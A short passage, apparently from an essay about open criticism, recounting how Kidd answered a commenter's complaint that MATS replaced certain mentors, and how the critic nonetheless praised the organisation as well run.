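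Plain speaking is risky too, because opponents search old forum posts for embarrassing material and a careless public accusation can harm innocent people. But an organisation that answers criticism well can benefit from it. In a comment on Kidd's post, a critic accused MATS of replacing mentors who worked on the real problems with people working on "useless but easy problems". Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, described how a committee had made the decision, and conceded that choosing the committee involved some bias. The critic still disagreed with him about research, but called MATS "the most impressively well-run organisation that I've encountered".
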